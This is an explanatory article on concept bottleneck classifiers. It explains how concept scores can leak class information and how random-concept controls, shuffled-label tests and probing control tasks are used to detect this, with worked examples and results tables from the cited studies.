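# Random-concept control tests for leakage in concept-based classifiers

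## What is a concept-based classifier, and what does it mean for one to leak?

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "red breast" or "hooked beak" for a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the input's class from those scores. Because people can read the concepts, the scores can serve as an explanation of the prediction. A random-concept control tests that explanation by replacing the meaningful concepts with random words, strings or directions and measuring how far the accuracy falls.

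The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts the class from the concept scores alone. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks were soon more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a general method for deep networks and gave it its present name. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works on CBMs.

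### From photograph to species

Suppose a CBM has to name the species in a photograph of a cardinal. The photograph first goes into the backbone, a pretrained network that usually stays frozen while the developer builds the rest of the model. The backbone turns the image into a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, called activations. The activations contain a lot of information about the picture, but no single activation has to correspond to anything a birder would recognise.

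Next comes the concept layer, which maps the $d$ activations to $K$ concept scores. When this map is linear, it is a matrix $W_c$ with $K$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and the score for "red breast" is the dot product of $z$ with the "red breast" row. The head then maps the $K$ scores to one score per species, usually with another matrix, $W_F$, and the species with the highest score is the prediction. With a constant term $b$, everything after the backbone comes to

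$$\text{class scores} = W_F\,(W_c\,z) + b.$$

The symbols $W_c$ and $W_F$ come from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which describes a bird classifier with 211 concepts and 200 species, built on a ResNet-18 backbone where $d$ is 512. So $W_c$ has 211 rows and 512 columns, and $W_F$ has 200 rows and 211 columns. A training penalty made $W_F$ sparse, leaving each species with about 25 to 35 nonzero weights. The explanation for "cardinal" is then a list of about thirty concepts, each with its score multiplied by its weight.

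### Where the concept scores come from

The concept layer needs a standard for what counts as a red breast, and Koh and colleagues used human labels. The dataset they used, CUB, has 11,788 bird photographs annotated with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and they trained a network to predict 112 of these attributes. The annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species, so that if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label.

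Labels like these rarely exist for the task at hand, so *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) takes them from a separate labelled dataset. For each concept, the post-hoc CBM fits a linear boundary in the backbone's activation space between images with the concept and images without it (the paper used 50 pairs per concept). The direction perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept's row of $W_c$.

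Concept scores can also come from a vision-language model, most often CLIP, without any concept labels. CLIP maps images and text into one shared space, where the dot product of an image and a phrase measures how well they match. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, in which the language model GPT-3 writes candidate descriptions of each class and CLIP's match between the image and each description serves as the concept score. Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) also takes its concepts from GPT-3, but it trains $W_c$ on top of any backbone so that each concept's scores rise and fall with CLIP's scores for the same phrase. It then drops the concepts whose learned scores match CLIP's poorly.

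Researchers usually measure how much accuracy is lost by using concepts by comparing the classifier with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on $z$. When the concept layer and the head are both linear, their product $W_F W_c$ is a single matrix acting on $z$. A probe could in principle find that matrix or a better one, so its accuracy is the usual ceiling. However, a concept-based classifier can exceed this ceiling when training images are scarce. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo scored 85.7% and the probe 87.4% with the full training sets. With one training image per class, LaBo scored 63.4% and the probe 51.7%, because LaBo's descriptions from GPT-3 supply knowledge that one image cannot.

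### Soft and hard scores, and the order of training

A concept score can be soft or hard. A soft score is a real number, either a probability between 0 and 1 or an unbounded value. A hard score is the yes-or-no value produced by thresholding a soft score. Post-hoc CBM, LaBo and Label-free CBM all pass soft scores to the head.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. In independent training the concept predictor trains on concept labels and the head trains on the true concept values, so the two meet only at test time. The drawback, which *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes as a train-test mismatch, is that the head must then work with noisy predictions after training on clean labels. Sequential training removes the mismatch by fitting the head to the concept predictor's actual outputs. Joint training fits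 both stages at once, by minimising

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{concept}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much an error on the concepts counts next to an error on the class. At $\lambda = 0$ the model is an ordinary network whose hidden units happen to have concept names. Post-hoc CBM, LaBo and Label-free CBM are sequential in this sense, since they fix the concept layer before fitting the head.

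The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the bird test images, the sequential model 24.3% and the independent model 24.0%. An ordinary network with no concepts misclassified 17.5%. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the concept scores shift in whatever way helped the class prediction.

### Leakage

A CBM leaks when its concept scores carry information about the class, or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept values carry. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, both make this precise with mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average drop in uncertainty about $B$ on learning $A$. In bits, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss is 1 and that of a foregone conclusion is 0. Write $C$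 for the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}$ for the predicted score and $Y$ for the class. The concept leaks class information when

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y).$$

Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task that has two yes-or-no concepts, where the class is 1 if at least one concept is present and 0 otherwise. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the class is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. When the first concept is present, the class must be 1, and when it is absent, the class is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing the first concept's true value therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so $I(C;Y)$ is 0.31 bits.

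Now suppose the model's soft score for the first concept is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only the second concept is present, and 0.1 when neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the score always identifies the first concept correctly, but the difference between 0.4 and 0.1 also reveals the class. $I(\hat{C};Y)$ is the full 0.81 bits, so a head could classify every input correctly from this one score. Thresholding the score before it reaches the head would remove the difference. When Parisini and colleagues trained a joint model on the task with $\lambda = 0.01$, the distribution of its scores for the first concept was closer to the class's distribution than to the concept's.

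The effect can be large on real data. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, using a single clinical concept at a time. Averaged over ten concepts, the root-mean-square error was 0.69 for a reference predictor given the concept's true value, 0.68 for independent models, 0.64 for sequential models and 0.47 for joint models. The joint models' error was close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts together. A single concept's true value does not contain enough information about the grade to explain such a low error, so the joint models' concept scores must have carried additional information.

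Sequential training can still leak, even though those figures make it look nearly safe. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, point out that a soft score depends on how far the input lies from the concept's decision boundary. The score therefore encodes that distance even when it has nothing to do with the concept, and a head trained on the scores can use it.

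Whether hard scores leak is more contested. Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction, while Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard scores can capture more about the data than one would expect. Part of the disagreement is about the set-up, because Parisini and colleagues use "hard CBM" to mean one with independent training, whose head is trained without predicted scores and so could not fit their quirks.

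Not everyone agrees that leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. A model whose list lacks "scales", for example, cannot reliably pick out reptiles without leakage. He therefore accepts some leakage if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as tools, but a weaker defence of their explanations, because the listed concepts still do not account for the whole prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no CBM's concepts could do so with an incomplete list.

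### Intervention and faithfulness

Correcting a concept in this way is called an intervention. A person replaces a predicted score with the true value, and the head recomputes the class. If the model gives the cardinal a low score for "red breast", a birder can raise it and see whether the predicted class changes. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, putting in the true values slightly increased the error.

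Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) offer an explanation for failures of this kind in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Training ensures that a score contains its concept, but not that it contains only its concept, so overwriting the score can also erase other information the head relies on. Parisini and colleagues accordingly treat a loss of accuracy under intervention as sure evidence of leakage in a CBM, but do not take good performance as proof that there is none.

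A user wants the explanation to be faithful, meaning that the concept scores track the concepts they are named after and the prediction depends on those scores as the explanation says. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) formalises the tracking part by defining a concept layer as faithful if it minimises the expected error in predicting the true concepts on inputs from the task itself.

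That can fail without leakage. Suppose the vision-language model that supplies the training labels marks "clouds" whenever there is sky. The "clouds" score will then track sky, and the explanation will be wrong even if the score carries no more information about the class than real clouds would. In the toy task above, by contrast, the thresholded concept is always right, but the prediction relies on something the concept's name does not describe.

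Class accuracy is a weak check on either problem, because training fits the head to whatever scores it receives. Swap the names "red breast" and "webbed feet" in a finished model and the explanations that use them become false, while every prediction stays the same. Scrambling the scores themselves need not hurt either. Take any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $M$ and replace $W_c$ with $M W_c$, which can mix every concept with every other. A head with matrix $W_F M^{-1}$ undoes the mixing exactly:

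$$(W_F M^{-1})(M W_c)\,z = W_F W_c\,z.$$

A linear head with no restriction on its weights can learn this correction in training, leaving accuracy unchanged. (A sparsity penalty can hinder unmixing, but not renaming.) An oracle head cannot learn the correction because it applies a fixed, correct rule from true concepts to classes, so scores that no longer match their concepts would generally lower its accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore limit their warning to heads that are optimised rather than fixed. For optimised heads, they argue, accuracy is a poor proxy for faithfulness, and the concept layer needs to be examined separately.

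## How does a random-concept control work, and why is a small gap a warning?

A concept-based classifier can be accurate even if the meanings of its concepts don't contribute to its predictions, because its trained head adapts to whatever scores it receives. A random-concept control checks for this by comparing the classifier with a second one, built in the same way from concepts unrelated to the task. If "pizza" and "treaty" separate bird species almost as well as "red breast" and "hooked beak" do, the accuracy of the bird concepts is not evidence that their meanings matter.

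### The procedure

The control takes five steps:

1. Fix everything except the concepts: the backbone, the training and test images, the number of concepts $K$, the type of head, and the head's regularisation (the penalty that keeps its weights small or sparse).
2. Draw $K$ random concepts and turn them into a concept layer by the route that the real concepts took. In a model based on CLIP, for example, the text encoder turns each random phrase into a vector, which becomes a row of $W_c$.
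3. Train a new head on the random concept scores.
4. Repeat with several fresh draws, and record the mean accuracy and its spread.
5. Compare that mean with the accuracy of the real concepts, with the linear probe and with chance.

Reusing the old head would make the comparison invalid. Its weights were trained on the real scores, so its accuracy would drop sharply on random ones, and this would show only that the scores had changed.

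The control needs to be repeated because one random set of concepts may score well by chance. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) averages three runs with different random seeds. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread over ten random initialisations. Changing only the initialisation captures variation from training but not variation between random concept sets, so the concepts need to be redrawn too.

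Keeping $K$ equal can take some care. For instance, Label-free CBM filters out concepts that match CLIP poorly, which may remove more random concepts than real ones. The researcher then has to match the two values of $K$ again.

Many methods also use class labels to pick the most useful concepts from a longer list. Wang and Paschke's classifier sends each image down a decision tree with a small group of concepts at each branch point. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, it scored 92.3% when a regression on the class labels selected the concepts and 81.3% when they were selected at random. All of these concepts were real. A control that compares selected real concepts with unselected random ones would therefore attribute some of the benefit of selection to the concepts' meaning.

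### The real-random gap

The real-random gap is the accuracy with real concepts minus the mean accuracy with random ones. A normalised version divides it by the real model's advantage over chance:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{random}}, \qquad \text{normalised gap} = \frac{A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

The normalised gap is 0 when random concepts do as well as real ones and 1 when random concepts do no better than guessing. It is negative when random concepts do better than real ones.

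Suppose a classifier for 200 bird species scores 70% with 300 real concepts. Five draws of 300 random words score 62%, 63%, 64%, 65% and 66%, a mean of 64%. A linear probe scores 74%, and chance is 0.5%. The gap between real and random concepts is 6 points. Dividing it by the model's 69.5-point advantage over chance gives a normalised gap of about 0.09, so replacing every concept with a meaningless one removes only about 9% of that advantage. All five draws fall below 70%, so the gap is probably not luck, but it is still small. The random scores are also close enough to the probe's 74% to show that the model keeps most of what a linear classifier can extract from the activations, even with random words.

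Suppose the same accuracies came from a task with two equally common classes. Chance would be 50% and the normalised gap 6/20, or 0.30, so the same 6 points would be a much larger share of the model's accuracy above chance. Wang and Paschke instead divide the gap by the random model's accuracy, without subtracting chance, which gives 9.4% in both tasks.

They also compared LaBo's concepts with the same number of random dictionary phrases, using a CLIP backbone with $d = 512$ and no sparsity penalty. The normalised gaps below are calculated from their accuracies, taking chance as one divided by the number of classes.

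| Dataset | $K$ | Real concepts (%) | Random concepts (%) | Linear probe (%) | Gap (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 60 | 90.93 | 89.20 | 94.59 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 200 | 70.98 | 68.50 | 77.53 | 2.48 | 0.04 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 84.62 | 79.15 | 95.00 | 5.47 | 0.07 |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 65.13 | 52.23 | 71.68 | 12.90 | 0.20 |
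| TinyImageNet (varied images) | 400 | 69.86 | 68.78 | 75.25 | 1.08 | 0.02 |

CUB and TinyImageNet have the same number of classes and, in this test, the same number of concepts, yet the gap is twelve times as large on CUB. A gap therefore applies only to the concept set, dataset and backbone tested, not to the method in general.

### The argument from a small gap

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows:

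1. The random concepts have no meaning that bears on the task.
2. The model with random concepts is nonetheless accurate.
3. So a model built in this way can be accurate without relying on what its concepts mean.
4. So the accuracy of the model with real concepts does not show that it relies on what they mean.

A model's accuracy is evidence that it uses its concepts' meanings only to the extent that such accuracy would be less likely if it didn't. The random-concept control estimates the accuracy to expect without those meanings. If the gap between the two accuracies is small, the model's accuracy is little evidence either way.

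A small gap is a warning only if both models do well. If both score 3%, there is no gap, but premise 2 fails, so we can't conclude anything about leakage.

These four lines do not show that the model with real concepts leaks, because the control trains a separate model and leaves the original unchanged. A bird classifier could have concept scores that are always right and a head that combines them exactly as an ornithologist would. Someone could still build an equally accurate model from random words on the same backbone, and the first classifier would be as faithful as before. A small gap is therefore compatible with both a faithful model and a leaking one. For the same reason, a normalised gap of 0.09 does not mean that 9% of the real model's performance comes from meaning.

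Researchers differ on how much to conclude from a small gap. Wang and Paschke read a low value of their ratio as a sign of "potential leakage", and the evidence supports little more than that. Tapli and colleagues found that CBMs with linear concept layers stayed above 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes, when random letter strings or terms from Roman law replaced the real concepts. They conclude that such a model "ignores the concept layer entirely". Part of their argument is that $W_F W_c$ is a single matrix, but this is true of every linear CBM, including one whose rows detect their concepts perfectly, so it cannot show whether the scores match their names.

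Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, draw a more cautious conclusion from a related comparison. They trained classifiers directly on the human concept annotations for each bird photograph, and the best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept-based models exceed 70%. The extra accuracy must come from something other than the annotations. They don't conclude that the models bypass their concepts, because the annotations are noisy and an image model may pick up gradations in the visual evidence that a yes-or-no label leaves out. They treat the discrepancy as a reason to audit the models directly, and a small gap between real and random concepts calls for the same response.

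### Kinds of random concept

Whether premise 1 holds depends on how the researcher makes the random concepts. The common choices preserve different features of the real model:

| Random concepts | What stays the same | What the control removes |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words | Text encoder, ordinary language | Deliberate relevance to the task |
| Letter strings | Text encoder | Dictionary meaning |
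| Words from an unrelated field | Text encoder, a real vocabulary | Relevance to the task |
| Gaussian directions | Number of scores | Language and the text encoder |
| Shuffled concept labels | Concept names, how often concepts occur and which occur together | The link between an image and its labels |

Random dictionary words are the closest imitation of a real concept list. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) made each random concept from one to five words drawn from the whole English vocabulary. Some draws will be relevant by chance, since the vocabulary includes "feather" and "yellow". They also built an intermediate set by putting one to three random colours before the word "wings". These phrases are relevant to birds but describe only one feature, so they help separate the effect of relevance from the effect of variety.

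Letter strings are less likely than unrelated words to be relevant by accident. Tapli and colleagues generated 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 lowercase letters. Some still contain real words, such as "box" in "hboxpfschan", and a text encoder that splits its input into fragments may respond to them. For the unrelated words, Tapli and colleagues took the nouns, verbs and adjectives from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and removed near-duplicates. The list includes "jurisprudentes" but also "record" and "handle", which could describe objects in photographs.

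A control can also use random Gaussian directions instead of words. Schmalwasser and colleagues filled $W_c$ with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, froze it and then trained the head. The accuracy of such a model cannot come from any property of language or of a text encoder, so this is the cleanest test of what $K$ arbitrary projections of the activations can do. It also differs most from the model under test. Text embeddings may cluster in one part of the space, whereas Gaussian directions are spread evenly across it, so the two can give different accuracies at the same $K$.

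Shuffling is for models that learn from concept labels. The researcher permutes the labels across the training images, so that each image receives another image's complete list, and then retrains the model. A list with "black crown" and "black throat" stays intact but may end up with a photograph of a gull. The concept names keep their meanings, and shuffling breaks only the connection between labels and images. Shuffling therefore tests whether a model needs correct concept supervision, while the other controls test whether it needs relevant concepts.

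A useful control sometimes has to preserve the suspected flaw. VLG-CBM trains its concept layer on labels from an object detector, which searches each image for concepts from the list for that image's class. The labels can therefore reveal the class regardless of what the concepts mean, and De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, attribute leakage in VLG-CBM to this class-dependent annotation. A control for such a model should keep a fixed list of random phrases for each class, because a phrase that the detector looks for in only one class can become a marker for that class. Ordinary random words might still miss the problem, because the detector will seldom find the objects they name, such as a pizza in a bird photograph.

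### Random concepts in TCAV

Random concepts served as a baseline before these classifiers existed. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method that measures how a concept such as "striped" influences a trained network's output for a class such as "zebra". An analyst collects striped images and random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The direction $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept, much as it does in a post-hoc CBM.

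Write $h(z)$ for the network's zebra score as a function of the activations $z$. For each zebra image, TCAV computes the directional derivative

$$S = \nabla h(z) \cdot v,$$

which is positive if a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which $S$ is positive.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a direction, and every direction yields a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, comparing the concept's images with a new batch of random images each time. A two-sided t-test checks whether the scores differ from 0.5, the value they would have if the direction raised the output as often as it lowered it. A Bonferroni correction makes the threshold stricter to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" received a high score for zebras but failed the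 test. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version of the test that compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors, which avoids assuming that a meaningless direction scores 0.5 on average.

TCAV also requires a result to beat a meaningless counterpart, but it tests one concept at a time in a fixed network, so it can reject "dotted" and keep "striped". A random-concept control replaces the whole concept set and trains a new head, so a small gap does not show which concept is faulty.

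### Control tasks and selectivity

A closer parallel comes from language research, where a probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal vectors. High accuracy might mean that the vectors encode grammar or that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to gauge the second possibility. They gave every distinct word a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

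On vectors from the language model ELMo, selectivity depended heavily on the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a function it can learn:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well at grammar, but the large one can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the large probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, barely changed the result. On a second task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on, the large probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones, for a selectivity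 of −0.7.

In a concept-based classifier, the number of concepts, $K$, plays a similar role to the number of hidden units. More random scores give the head more inputs to fit, so a gap is hard to interpret without knowing $K$. However, a control task randomises the labels and keeps the vectors, while a random-concept control keeps the labels and randomises the scores that reach the head.

Low selectivity should be interpreted as cautiously as a small gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe used the relevant structure, but does not show that the structure is absent. What selectivity measures also depends on the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's internal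 state would succeed, which happens more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at a given position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do using position alone. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe could beat it only by using something other than position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that giving each word a fixed random tag removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors, and finds that this measure does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

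*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. To memorise the words' tags, a probe needs vectors that identify the words. Similarly, a random concept such as "pizza" adds no knowledge of birds, so any accuracy it supports comes from the backbone's activations, which the random scores pass on to the head.

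## What happens when concepts are irrelevant to the task or their labels are shuffled?

A researcher can also test for leakage by training the concept layer on labels that should not help predict the class. The concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or relevant but with their labels shuffled among the images. Either way, the researcher can calculate beforehand how accurate a classifier could be with only the true concept values, which is often no better than chance. Any accuracy above that level must come from other information in the concept scores. The approach goes back to two papers from 2021 and a follow-up from 2022, all of which found leakage through very few concepts.

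### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a CBM to tell whether a digit is odd or even from just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore absent from every image, so a head given their true values could do no better than 50% accuracy.

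They used sequential training, so the concept network learned without any odd-or-even labels. The finished model still classified 69% of the test images correctly.

The concept network should give every image a low probability for both concepts, but the probabilities need not be equal. A 9 might score 0.02 on "is a 4" and a 0 only 0.001, because a 9 looks more like a 4. Thresholding would turn both scores into "absent", but a head that receives the raw numbers can tell the two images apart. Each score reflects the image's distance from a decision boundary, so an image's scores on the two concepts act as rough coordinates for its position in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the two concept scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the images' first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. That component alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

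The amount of leakage also depends on how the developer builds the concept predictor. In another test, three mutually exclusive concepts were relevant to the class but did not determine it, and predicting the class from their true values gave 74.5% accuracy. Using the predicted scores instead gave 95.9% when the scores could take any value and 89.5% when a sigmoid function limited them to between 0 and 1. Both models had the same concepts, so neither figure measures how well those concepts explain the class.

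### What joint training adds

In sequential training, class information gets into the scores only as a by-product of learning the concepts. Joint training can add it directly, because the class loss also adjusts the concept predictor. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A jointly trained model can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. Both concepts are still predicted correctly after thresholding, but the head can identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

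On the knee X-rays, the joint models of Margeloiu and colleagues did almost equally well whichever single concept they used. Their errors fell between 0.44 and 0.50, while the reference predictor's ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The lowest joint error came from one of the two concepts with a reference error of 0.80. This test is less clean than the one on digits because the clinical concepts are relevant to the grade. But the joint models leaked even though their loss weighted concept and grade errors equally ($\lambda = 1$).

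Stopping this leakage would not by itself make the scores faithful. Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. On the bird photographs, the maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird in both independent and joint models. They caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept-based models.

### Uninformative concepts in two dimensions

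Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the effect with points on a plane, where the cause is easier to see. Their "blobs" dataset has four clusters, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, which belong to classes 0, 1, 0 and 1 respectively. The concept is present only in the upper two clusters. Each class therefore has the concept half the time, so knowing the concept's true value doesn't help predict the class.

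The concept predictor only has to separate the upper clusters from the lower ones, so its soft score rises roughly with height. The scores therefore keep the four clusters in order, which lets a flexible head recover each point's class. This experiment used a nearest-neighbour head, which gives each point the majority class among the three training points with the most similar scores. A linear head would do worse, because it can split the scores at only one threshold and would misclassify at least one of the four clusters. How much a model leaks in practice therefore depends on the head as well as the scores.

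The same paper repeats the digit experiment with "is a 3" and "is a 4" as the concepts. Its main results are these:

| Data | Soft scores (%) | Hard scores (%) | Hard scores averaged with dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 85.6 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Blobs, concept always absent | 98.1 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Blobs, concept ambiguous in one class | 99.7 | 51.9 | 95.2 |
| Digits without 3s and 4s | 67.3 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
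| All digits | 64.2 | 59.6 | 59.8 |

Thresholding removed the whole boost on the uninformative concepts without removing legitimate information, as the last row shows. With all ten digits present, 3 is odd, 4 is even, and the other eight digits are split evenly between odd and even. The true concept values therefore allow about 60% accuracy (all of one fifth of the images and half of the rest), and hard scores reached 59.6%.

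The last column uses Monte Carlo dropout, a way of estimating a network's uncertainty. Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and runs each input through the network many times. Lockhart and colleagues thresholded the output of every run and averaged the yes-or-no answers, so a score of 0.7 means the network predicted the concept was present in 70% of the runs. Points far from the boundary get a score near 0 or 1 regardless of their exact distance, so most of the information about distance is lost. Averaging the soft outputs instead barely helped, leaving accuracy on the blobs at 83.7%.

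Lockhart and colleagues wanted to keep uncertainty because it can be useful. In the third row of the table, the concept is impossible to determine for one class and clear for the other, so an uncertain score indicates the first class. Averaging the hard answers raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%, which they count as a legitimate gain without leakage. Under the mutual-information definition it is still leakage, because the score carries much more information about the class than the concept's true value does. A user could at least understand a score of 0.5 as "unsure", but the concept would not explain the prediction.

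### How far hard scores solve the problem

Hard scores worked well in these experiments partly because there were only one or two of them, and each can take only two values. Mahinpei and colleagues tried larger sets of meaningless concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They defined each concept by drawing a random hyperplane through the space of pixel values and labelling the images on one side "true". The soft model trained a network to predict these labels and passed its probabilities on, while the hard model used the yes-or-no labels. The task was again to tell odd from even:

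| Number of concepts | Hard (%) | Soft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem with both soft and hard scores. But the hard values here are the concepts' true values, so they cannot leak under the mutual-information definition. The result instead shows that meaningless concepts can be predictive without leakage, and thresholding cannot prevent this.

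The type of concept label matters too. Saralajew and colleagues trained joint CBMs on CUB, then fitted linear classifiers to the concept scores before and after thresholding. With separate labels for each photograph, thresholding lowered species accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%. With the usual majority-vote labels, which are identical for every bird of a species, accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. Majority voting gives each species its own pattern of yes-or-no values, so a model can encode the species in thresholded scores while matching every concept label.

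Joint training can also add class information to concept scores that remains after the scores are thresholded into yes-or-no answers. In another experiment, Saralajew and colleagues used a network that scores each concept from a small patch of the image. Adding the class loss raised species accuracy with thresholded scores from 46.0% to 55.3% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Hard scores lower class accuracy even where they stop leakage. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to two problems. The concept list may be missing something the class depends on, and a model that predicts concepts separately cannot represent relations between them, such as "fur" and "scales" excluding each other. Soft scores can make up for both problems by leaking. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage directly and finds none in hard CBMs, but their class accuracy is poor on PartImageNet, where 40 concepts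 have to distinguish 151 classes.

### Shuffled concept labels

An irrelevant concept has to be found or invented for each task, whereas shuffling works with any labelled dataset. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, used it to compare four kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 143 and 892 concepts labelled by CLIP. If image $x_i$ has concept labels $c_i$ and class $y_i$, the test gives it the concept labels of another training image, where $\pi$ is a random permutation of the images:

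$$(x_i,\; c_i,\; y_i) \;\longrightarrow\; (x_i,\; c_{\pi(i)},\; y_i).$$

Park shuffled the validation set in the same way and retrained every model with its original settings, then measured class accuracy on the test images.

After shuffling, nothing in an image helps predict its concept labels. If 20% of the images have the label "has wheels", the best prediction is 0.2 for every image, whether it shows a truck or a frog. A concept predictor that learned this would give every image the same scores, so the head's accuracy should be at chance, which is 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

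With shuffled concept labels on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 0.010 for both a hard CBM and Park's own model, which groups images by typical combinations of concepts and, like the hard CBM, passes yes-or-no values to the head. A stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts with a Gaussian distribution, scored 0.050. Label-free CBM scored 0.653. Elsewhere, the same paper reports accuracies with correct labels of 0.648 for Label-free CBM and 0.620 for the hard CBM. On CIFAR-10, Label-free CBM was also almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with correct ones, while the hard CBM and Park's model stayed at or near chance.

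Label-free CBM did not need correct concept labels to classify these images. Its head receives 892 continuous scores, rescaled to amplify even small differences between images. Because the shuffled labels gave the concept layer nothing real to learn, its rows were probably close to arbitrary directions in the activation space.

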